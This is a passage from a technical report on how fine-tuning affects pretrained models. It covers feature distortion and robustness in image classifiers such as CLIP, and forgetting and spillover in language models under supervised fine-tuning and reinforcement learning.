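Here w\* is the correct overall rule, and σ_min is the smallest average squared size of the shifted inputs in any direction. The angle θ measures how far the pretrained features are from the directions missing from training. The theorem requires cos θ > 0, which means that no combination of the features depends on familiar directions alone. Finally, φ measures how far the starting output layer v₀ is from the correct one v\*:

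$$\varphi^2 = \bigl|(v_0^\top v_*)^2 - (v_*^\top v_*)^2\bigr|$$

With perfect features (ε = 0) and a random output layer, the right-hand side is positive, so fine-tuning always makes some error on the shifted data. Linear probing would make none if the training data are rich enough to determine the output layer. With poor features, ε can exceed the other term, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the error. The theorem also guarantees errors only in some of the unseen directions, although Kumar and colleagues suspect that a stronger version is true.

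When the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning provably does better than linear probing on familiar data, because it can adjust the features to fit the task exactly and linear probing usually can't. The proof that linear probing first keeps fine-tuning from distorting the features covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone would be enough. The case for the two-step method in practice therefore rests on experiments.

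### Do real networks behave this way?

Several of the theory's predictions held in deep networks. On the 17 animal categories, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of new subtypes by 0.0167. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. Fine-tuning still did worse than linear probing when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen with labels from the shifted data, averaging 61.3% accuracy across the ten shifts compared with 67.1%.

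The first result supports the theory only weakly. In the linear network, features in unseen directions don't move at all, but here the features of new subtypes moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. Real images share edges, colours and textures, so an unfamiliar image is rarely at right angles to everything in the training data.

Fine-tuning also did better than linear probing when the theory's conditions didn't hold. With a pretrained network that was about 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning scored 71% on the new animal subtypes and linear probing scored 66%. When the pretrained features are poor, changing them loses less useful information and helps more.

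### Robustness lost without changing the features

CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning. It encodes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose encoded caption best matches the image's features, so the encoded captions serve as a ready-made output layer. In this "zero-shot" use, one version of CLIP correctly classified 77.6% of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, according to *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023). After it was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on these renditions fell to 70.6% with linear probing, 52.4% with full fine-tuning and 72.9% with probing followed by fine-tuning.

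Linear probing left the features untouched, so feature distortion can't explain why it lost 7 points. The new output layer must have weighted the features in a way that suits photographs better than paintings, like the final layers in Uselis and Oh's experiments. Full fine-tuning lost another 18 points, which distortion could explain. Linear probing before full fine-tuning recovered most of the 25 points.

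The two-direction network shows why fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing, but not why accuracy would fall below the zero-shot level. If v starts at 1.5, as a decent ready-made output weight might, fine-tuning raises it to about 1.65 and moves the output on the unseen direction closer to the correct value.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Effective robustness is how far a network's accuracy under shift exceeds what its accuracy on familiar data predicts. In pretrained networks, it rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, but some remained on artistic renditions and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never had much effective robustness.

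Accuracy on the shifted data kept rising while effective robustness fell. For CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set, the line fitted to ordinary models was

$$\ln\frac{a_{\text{new}}}{1-a_{\text{new}}} = 0.83\,\ln\frac{a_{\text{old}}}{1-a_{\text{old}}} - 0.47$$

where a is accuracy as a fraction. Suppose that a network halfway through fine-tuning scores 90% on the old test set and 83% on the new one. The line predicts 79.5%, so its effective robustness is 3.5 points. If it finishes at 97% and 92%, the prediction is 91.8% and the advantage has almost disappeared, even though the network is better on both test sets.

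The formula also helps to interpret the first row of the table above. Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuned network scored 97.3% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, and their linear probe scored 91.8%. From those scores, the formula predicts 92.5% and 82.3% on the rebuilt test set, and both actual results were within half a point of the prediction. Fine-tuning scored higher on the rebuilt set because it was more accurate in general, and neither method made the network unusually robust.

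Andreassen and colleagues found high effective robustness during fine-tuning whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. Larger networks, more varied pretraining data and harder fine-tuning examples all raised peak effective robustness. Near its peak, one network correctly classified 10% of the ImageNet images that every ordinary model in the comparison had misclassified. It seems to have misclassified different images from the other models, and fine-tuning made it more like them.

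Forgetting the pretraining task does not appear to be the main reason fine-tuning reduces effective robustness. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

### Averaging the old and new weights

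Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed fine-tuning CLIP as usual and then averaging each weight with its original value:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Averaging with α = 0.5 raised mean accuracy on five ImageNet shifts by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, the averaged network beat the fine-tuned one by 1.7 to 23.2 points, while losing at most 0.3 points on familiar data. It is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original.

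If only the output layer has changed, averaging the two networks' weights is the same as averaging their logits. Suppose that for a painted dog, the original network's dog logit is 1.0 higher than its cat logit, while the fine-tuned network's is 0.4 lower. The average favours "dog" by 0.3. On a photograph that the original network gets wrong by a margin of 0.5 and the fine-tuned network gets right by a margin of 3, the average is right by 1.25. Averaging helps when each network tends to have larger margins on the images it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

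This reasoning doesn't apply to a fully fine-tuned network, because its output isn't a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that does no better than random guessing. But Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high along the straight line between a pretrained network's weights and those of its fine-tuned version, presumably because fine-tuning started from the pretrained weights. It remained an open question why accuracy under distribution shift is often higher in the middle of that line than at either end.

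They also found that small changes to the training settings could greatly alter robustness without visibly changing accuracy on familiar data. Higher learning rates often improved ImageNet accuracy but made accuracy under shift much worse. A developer who checks only familiar data can choose the less robust network without noticing, though averaging makes this choice matter less.

### When the features survive and the logits don't

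*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest challenge to the idea that fine-tuning ruins features. Mai and colleagues took classifiers that could already recognize all the classes, fine-tuned them on images of about half the classes in a new style, such as sketches, and then tested them on all the classes in that style. On renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the classes used for fine-tuning but fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the others.

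Although this looks like severe forgetting, fine-tuning improved the network's features for the classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Mai and colleagues tested the features without the output layer, using a nearest-mean classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average features are closest. With this classifier, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5% after fine-tuning.

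The damage was in the balance between the two groups of classes. Suppose a classifier knows cats, dogs, chickens and foxes, and its owner fine-tunes it on drawings of cats and dogs. A drawing of a chicken might have these logits:

| | Cat | Dog | Chicken | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| After fine-tuning | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

One can split the probability of "chicken" into two factors:

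$$p(\text{chicken}) = p(\text{chicken or fox}) \times p(\text{chicken} \mid \text{chicken or fox})$$

Before fine-tuning this is 92% × 88% = 81%, and afterwards it is 10% × 88% = 9%. The network can still tell chickens from foxes equally well, but it is now much less likely to give either answer.

Cross-entropy loss makes a model fine-tuned on only some of its classes less likely to predict the absent ones. For each training example, the loss pushes down the logits of every class except the correct one, and an absent class is never correct. The output weights of the absent classes therefore all move in nearly the same direction, and their logits fall together and keep the same order.

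Mai and colleagues corrected this by adding one number, γ, to the logits of all absent classes. In the example, γ = 3 raises "chicken" to 6 and restores the right answer. Temperature scaling could not do this, because it never changes which logit is largest. They estimated γ in two ways without images of the absent classes. In the first, they measured the typical gap between the two groups' logits on the fine-tuning data. In the second, they treated some of the fine-tuning classes as absent and looked for the γ that balanced accuracy between the groups.

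The table shows percentage accuracy, with the classes used in fine-tuning before the slash and the classes left out of it after the slash. Office-Home is a dataset of images of everyday objects in several styles.

| Network | ImageNet renditions and sketches | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.5 / 23.8 | 61.8 / 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 / 3.5 | 88.3 / 22.4 |
| With γ from the logit gap | 80.3 / 30.5 | 87.7 / 44.9 |
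| With γ from pretend-absent classes | 60.1 / 54.0 | 82.3 / 63.1 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 / 69.8 | 81.2 / 82.9 |

The correction recovers a great deal of accuracy, but the title slightly overstates its success. On Office-Home, neither version quite restored the pretrained accuracy on absent classes. The two estimates of γ also gave very different results, and a larger γ raises accuracy on absent classes but lowers it on the others. Training on all the classes still gave much higher accuracy on the absent ones than the correction did.

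The benefits were smaller when the fine-tuning classes were few or closely related, such as all dog breeds. They also depended on the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent worked with a wide range of settings, while Adam and similar methods did noticeable damage unless the learning rate was low enough.

### Why the two accounts disagree

Both results follow from the way one training step changes the features z of an image x that isn't in the training data. For a linear feature layer, N training images x_i and a learning rate η, the change is

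$$\Delta z = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i^\top x)\,\nabla_{z_i}\mathcal{L}$$

Each training image changes the new image's features in proportion to x_iᵀx, which measures how much the two inputs overlap. In Kumar and colleagues' unseen directions, the overlap is zero, so the features stay the same while the output layer adapts to the features that did change. A sketch of a chicken does overlap with sketches of cats and dogs, so if adapting to sketches requires similar changes for all the animals, training on cats and dogs also improves the chicken's features.

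The experiments also started from different output layers. In their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues attached a new random layer, which forces large changes at the start of fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues kept the pretrained layer, which already gave sensible answers, so Kumar and colleagues' theory would imply less distortion.

Feature distortion is therefore the more likely explanation when the classes stay the same but the images differ greatly from the fine-tuning data, especially if the output layer started from random weights. Mismatched logits are more likely when the images are similar in style but the network must recognise classes that were missing from fine-tuning. Adding γ has no obvious benefit in the first case, because there are no missing classes to add it to.

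The recommendations differ too. In Mai and colleagues' tests, linear probing gave a worse trade-off than full fine-tuning between the classes in the fine-tuning data and the absent classes, because it couldn't adapt the features to the new style. Freezing the output layer was also worse than full fine-tuning. On Office-Home, it lowered nearest-mean accuracy on absent classes from 73.7% to 69.5%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 75.8%. They suspect that a network with a frozen output layer can lower the absent classes' logits only by altering its features.

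Linear probing with labelled images from the new distribution, as in Uselis and Oh's experiments, can show which problem a network has. If probing doesn't restore accuracy, changing the logits won't help much.

### CLIP at matched learning rates

Hwang and Cheung (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, found that the CLIP models with the largest pretraining datasets lost the most robustness when fine-tuned on small datasets, and ended up less robust than models with less pretraining. The supervised models in the study did not show this pattern, so the cause may be related to how CLIP learns from captions.

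Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them, can limit the damage. Comparisons with full fine-tuning often use a different learning rate for each method, which makes it hard to tell whether the method or the learning rate causes the difference. Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, fine-tuned CLIP 80 times on satellite or pet images, using the same four learning rates for both methods. Xia measured what CLIP retained by its zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 60.2% before fine-tuning.

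| Fine-tuning data | Method | Accuracy on that data | CIFAR-100, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 11.3% |
| Satellite images | LoRA | 96.6% | 45.1% |
| Pets | Full fine-tuning | 88.9% | 8.5% |
| Pets | LoRA | 70.8% | 58.0% |

LoRA's average accuracy on pets is low mostly because it reached only 19.1% at the lowest learning rate. At the highest rate, it reached 91.9% on pets and kept 51.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.2% and 5.0% for full fine-tuning at its best setting. Learning less about the new task therefore can't fully explain LoRA's advantage on CIFAR-100. The comparison still isn't completely fair, because the same learning rate can change the two kinds of network by different amounts.

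The collapse on CIFAR-100 also doesn't prove that full fine-tuning destroyed the features. Zero-shot classification compares image features with caption encodings, and CLIP's caption encoder did not change. If fine-tuning shifted the image features so that they no longer matched the caption encodings, accuracy would collapse even if the features still separated the classes. A nearest-mean test like Mai and colleagues' could show whether they did, but Xia does not report one.

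### Attention and features as causes

Xia also measured how broadly the fine-tuned networks spread their attention over each image. Networks that kept broader attention retained more zero-shot accuracy, with correlations of 0.61 for satellite images and 0.90 for pets. Xia presents these correlations as descriptive, not causal, since the learning rate could affect both attention and accuracy.

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, tested attention more directly, using small vision transformers rather than CLIP. Some copied a pretrained network's attention while learning their own features from scratch. Ponnock then added a penalty that made different parts of an image attend to more varied places. The strongest penalty reduced the overlap in attention by 0.025, about half the difference in overlap between the copying networks and fine-tuned ones.

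Robustness did not detectably change. Ponnock defines effective robustness as accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on familiar data, which differs from the definition used elsewhere in this report. Between networks with equal accuracy on familiar data, the average change was less than one percentage point at every penalty strength. But there were only three training runs per strength, and the 95% intervals extended at least 2.6 points either way, so a moderate effect remains possible. The penalty only moved attention away from the pattern in fine-tuned networks, so the experiment didn't test the effect of moving attention toward it.

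The result is consistent with the idea that a network's robustness depends on its features rather than its attention, but doesn't establish it. The difference in robustness was also smaller than it first seemed. When training stopped early, the copying networks were 1.8 to 5.8 points less robust than the fine-tuned ones. When Ponnock trained the copying networks to the end, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 1.1 points, although their attention had barely changed.

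Limiting how far the features can move gives better evidence that they matter. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, added the squared change in an image's features to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\lVert r_{\text{fine-tuned}} - r_{\text{original}}\rVert^2$$

Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, one of the feature dictionaries described in the previous section. It lets fine-tuning strengthen or weaken the dictionary features already active in an image but penalises activating others. The table compares these methods after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Similarity measures how closely the arrangement of features matches the original, ignoring rotation and overall scale. The last column gives the share of dictionary features that stayed the same.

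| Method | ImageNet | Four shifted test sets | Similarity | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 0.40 | 19% |
| Weight averaging | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.83 | 43% |
| Penalty on feature change | 82.8% | 64.5% | 1.00 | 67% |
| Dictionary method | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.99 | 78% |

Ordinary fine-tuning drastically rearranged the features. Both penalties prevented this and improved accuracy under shift by more than 5 points. Which features survived seems to matter much less, since the dictionary method kept more of them than the simple penalty but was only 0.1 points more accurate on the shifted data. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary method's main advantage is making the changes easier to interpret.

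Preserving the features is also not enough. The simple penalty reached 78.6% accuracy on artistic renditions, while Kumar and colleagues' linear probe, which left the features unchanged, reached 70.6%. The training procedures differed in other ways, but the output layer probably accounts for some of this gap.

Staying close to the original features can hurt performance when they suit the task badly. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, CLIP had an F1 score of 11.0 out of 100 without fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 35.6, compared with 34.7 for the simple penalty and 30.8 for an equal average of the old and new weights. The dictionary method reached 38.1, perhaps because it gave the network more freedom to change how strongly it used each feature.

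## Narrow fine-tuning, forgetting and side effects in language models

A language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions may become worse at writing code. This loss of an existing ability is called forgetting. The model may also start answering history questions in a different style without getting more of them wrong. Both are examples of off-target change, or spillover, which is any unintended change on inputs outside the fine-tuning task. Forgetting is spillover that lowers performance.

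### Measuring what changed

The simplest measure of forgetting compares test scores before and after fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, define the gain as the rise in accuracy on the new task, and the drop as the average fall in accuracy on M other tasks:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl[\mathrm{acc}_{\text{before}}(j) - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{after}}(j)\bigr]$$

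If fine-tuning lowers accuracy on code from 60% to 50% and on general knowledge from 80% to 78%, the average drop is 6 points. The average can hide damage, because an improvement on one old task cancels a loss on another.

*Minifinetuning* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) instead uses perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. Fine-tuning should lower perplexity on the specialised text, and any rise on general text counts as lost general ability. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) measures spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on other inputs, so improvements count as well as damage.

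A lower score on an old task doesn't always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, split the loss on an old task into two parts. If S is the set of possible answers to the old task and y is the correct one, then

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\ln p(y \mid x, S)}_{\text{confusion}} \;\underbrace{-\,\ln p(S \mid x)}_{\text{leakage}}$$

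Suppose a model gives "positive", the correct label for a film review, a probability of 72%, "negative" 18% and all other tokens 10%. After it learns to label news topics, these probabilities become 18%, 2% and 80%. The model now separates the two review labels better, since "positive" gets 90% of their combined probability instead of 80%. But their combined probability has fallen from 90% to 20%, so the loss on the review rises from 0.33 to 1.71.

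Ruscio and colleagues found this pattern when they trained three families of small language models on film reviews and then on news topics. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion fell in 16. Three of the models no longer gave any correct answers to the old task when they could choose any token, but were right 63%, 78% and 81% of the time when limited to the two old answers. Mai and colleagues' fine-tuned image classifiers had a similar problem. They gave lower logits to the absent classes, but their features still separated those classes.

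### Why one edit changes other answers

Fine-tuning on one input changes the output on another because both outputs depend on the same weights. For a model with a single output f(x), the gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output rises per unit increase in each weight. With squared error and a learning rate η, one training step on input x₁ with target y₁ changes the output on x₂ by approximately

$$\Delta f(x_2) \approx \eta\,\bigl(y_1 - f(x_1)\bigr)\,\nabla f(x_1)\cdot\nabla f(x_2)$$

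The last factor is the overlap of the two gradients. The previous section's formula for linear features is a special case where the overlap depends only on the inputs.

If a model has two weights and its output has gradients of (1, 0) for x₁ and (0.6, 0.8) for x₂, the smallest weight change that raises the output on x₁ by 1 is (1, 0). This change also raises the output on x₂ by 0.6. If the gradient for x₂ were (0, 1), the output on x₂ would not change.

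Moving the weights less doesn't necessarily reduce side effects. If both gradients were ten times as long, a change of (0.1, 0) would be enough for x₁, but the output on x₂ would still rise by 0.6. With the original gradients, a change of (1, −0.75) would leave the output on x₂ unchanged, even though it moves the weights further. However, it would lower the output by 0.75 on any input with a gradient of (0, 1).

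Awasthi and colleagues prove a general lower limit on spillover. Let r₀ be the list of the model's initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, and let σ_max be the most that a weight change of length one can alter the outputs on those examples. Let γ² be the overlap with other inputs, defined as the smallest average squared change in their outputs when the weights move a distance of one in any direction spanned by the fine-tuning gradients. For some constant c,

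$$\text{spillover} \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

In the example with two weights, γ is 0.6 if x₂ is the only other input, and the spillover is half of 0.6², or 0.18.

The theorem assumes squared error, gradient descent and so few examples that the weights barely move. It weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ is then a minimum over more directions. In tests on linear and simple non-linear models, spillover followed gradient overlap rather than the distance between inputs. Language models usually train on thousands of examples with Adam, an optimiser that mixes the current gradient with stored earlier ones. In the 13 runs that Ruscio and colleagues analysed step by step, the stored gradients increased leakage overall, while the current gradients reduced it.

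### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers, which often come from another model. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers itself and a program scores them. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the two losses are

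$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{examples}}\bigl[\ln \pi(y \mid x)\bigr], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[A(x, y)\,\ln \pi(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where A is the answer's score relative to the others.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much the two methods make a model forget. A method can look harmless only because it has taught the model little, so they trained dozens of models with each method, using the same prompts but different settings. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between gaining new abilities and keeping old ones. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model was trained on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, and the robot controller OpenVLA was trained to pick up a can.

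As the models improved on the new task, their performance on old tasks stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's answers from the original ones. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

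$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a question has two correct answers and one wrong one, to which the original model gives probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. One fine-tuned model gives them 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, and another gives them 98%, 1% and 1%. Both fine-tuned models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models is 0.43 for the first and 1.72 for the second. The second model almost never gives one of the correct answers, with no gain in accuracy over the first.

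Shenfeld and colleagues studied this kind of choice in a small experiment. They trained a network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The digit task was to tell even from odd, and any even digit was a correct answer for an even number. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct answer equally. One supervised version labelled every even number 0 and every odd number 1, which trained the network to stop giving the other correct answers.

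For each possible predictor, the table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve explained.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in activations, best of two measures | 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small task to separate the effect of the training answers from that of the training algorithm, and found that the answers mattered more. For each image, they calculated the label probabilities closest to the original network's among those that always gave a correct label. Supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from these probabilities preserved more accuracy on clothing images than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers of a network trained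 by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning.

An experiment on the chemistry task tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. Adding wrong answers to supervised fine-tuning made little difference.

Their mathematical explanation starts from the fact that discarding a model's wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives the closest distribution that is always correct. In the example above, this turns 40%, 40% and 20% into 50%, 50% and 0%. They prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent. "Closest" means the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). This is the reverse of the direction that predicted forgetting best, though both directions predicted it well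 in the small experiment.

### When KL divergence is a poor guide

The relationship was weaker in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, with an R² of 0.71. The geometric account suggests that KL divergence on the new task can predict forgetting because, if the overlap between the new and old tasks is fixed, a larger change on the new task causes more spillover. It also suggests that the prediction should fail when new tasks overlap with the old ones by different amounts, since the same KL divergence may then cause more forgetting after one new task than after another.

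Tests by other researchers gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation is based on only six fine-tuned models, so neither result is strong evidence.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that one should measure KL divergence on the old task instead. They prove that the change in average reward on that task is at most

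$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and the last factor is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, answers have up to 200 tokens and the divergence is 0.0001 per token, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. No such guarantee holds for KL divergence on the new task, but that is much easier to measure, because developers often lack the old data.

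Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers collected from the original model caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. If a model's own correct answers are the closest correct targets, fine-tuning on them should have caused little forgetting. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially. The targets alone therefore don't determine how much a model forgets, and the learning rate may have contributed, as discussed below.

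### Reinforcement learning can forget too

Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models by reinforcement learning on a series of recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found severe forgetting. They suspect that earlier studies underestimated forgetting because the models' pretraining data probably included similar material.

A model can forget even when its prompts come from a fixed dataset. Its answers change during training, and so does the set of prompts it can still learn from, because a prompt gives no training signal once all the model's answers to it are right. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect by saving the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and using supervised fine-tuning to train one model on them in their original order and another on the same answers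 shuffled.

They measured unrecovered loss, the average gap between a model's best earlier accuracy on each prompt and its current accuracy. A prompt on which accuracy has fallen from 80% to 50% contributes 30 points. The original order caused more unrecovered loss than shuffling in all six combinations of model and subject. For a Llama model learning to program, shuffling reduced the loss from 12.4 points to 4.3 and raised final accuracy from 53.2% to 57.0%. However, models trained in the original order reached higher peaks on individual prompts, and in two of the six cases they finished with higher accuracy.

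### The learning-rate objection

Much of the forgetting that researchers attribute to supervised fine-tuning may come from learning rates that are too high. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on medical calculations at two learning rates. General accuracy below is the average over tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming. All figures are percentages.

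| Model | Medical accuracy, 10⁻⁶ | Medical accuracy, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General accuracy, 10⁻⁶ | General accuracy, 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

The higher rate raised medical accuracy by 2.4 points on average and lowered general accuracy by 31 points. Even this higher rate was below 10⁻⁵, the lowest that Shenfeld and colleagues tried for supervised fine-tuning of language models. Their comparison may therefore have missed the settings at which supervised fine-tuning causes the least forgetting. This objection applies less to their digit experiment, in which they tried 15 learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³.

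Chen and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting in their experiments, but the models didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general knowledge questions. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Smaller batches give the model more updates per pass through the data, which may explain how it still learned enough at the lower rate.

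They also compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method that isn't reinforcement learning. The model generates an answer, and a copy that is also given the example answer provides the target probabilities for each token. The table shows the gain on the new task and, after the slash, the average loss on nine older abilities, both in points.

| New task | Method | Settings chosen for gain alone | Settings chosen for gain minus loss |
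|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised | 36.8 / 8.5 | 34.6 / 1.4 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 38.3 / 6.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.7 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 / 2.1 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | Supervised | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
| Bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.8 / 8.5 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

On chemistry, accepting a gain 2.2 points smaller avoided 7.1 of the 8.5 points lost to supervised fine-tuning. On the bar exam, taking the loss into account didn't change the result for supervised fine-tuning, but it cut the loss from self-distillation by 3.1 points while barely reducing its gain. Self-distillation was clearly better on this task. The results for tool use are less certain, because Joshi and colleagues had only 97 test examples and used them both to choose the settings and to report the scores.

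Most of the losses were on tests that required the model to write an answer, while scores on multiple-choice tests were fairly stable. This would fit the leakage that Ruscio and colleagues measured, but Joshi and colleagues didn't test whether the models still had the knowledge they seemed to have lost.

Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate can do more damage to a model's general abilities, even when the training loss is the same. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at different learning rates and compared the results at equal training loss. Higher rates led to lower scores on general tests and rotated the main directions of the hidden states further.

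They attribute this to diminishing returns from larger steps. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 1 and rotates the features by 1 degree, while a step of size 2 lowers the loss by only 1.5 and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes either three small steps, which rotate the features by 3 degrees in total, or two large steps, which rotate them by 4 degrees.

### Narrow data or aggressive optimisation?

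In the experiments on medical calculations and chemistry, aggressive optimisation seems to have caused most of the damage, since gentler settings avoided most of it on the same data. The bar exam results show that a low learning rate isn't always enough. When the loss on older abilities was kept within 3 points, supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points instead of 23.3, while self-distillation gained 18.5.

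Lin and colleagues' theory also leaves room for damage at low learning rates. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, they prove that the increase in loss on general text is at most

$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where λ is the effective step size, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first. Since this is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that any damage must remain.

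One way to test the role of narrow data is to add broader data and keep the rest of the training the same. Belcak and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 270 million parameters on medical papers. Its perplexity fell by 10.9% on medical text and rose by 1.0% on general text. When general text made up half of each batch, medical perplexity fell by a somewhat smaller 8.6%, but general perplexity rose by only 0.1%. LoRA had preserved more of CLIP's abilities in Xia's experiments, but here it raised general perplexity by 1.7%, more than full fine-tuning did, and lowered medical perplexity by only 8.5%.

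*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that if supervised fine-tuning uses only new examples, the best solution gives the old behaviour no probability. If a share λ of the examples shows the old behaviour, the best solution gives that behaviour a probability of λ.

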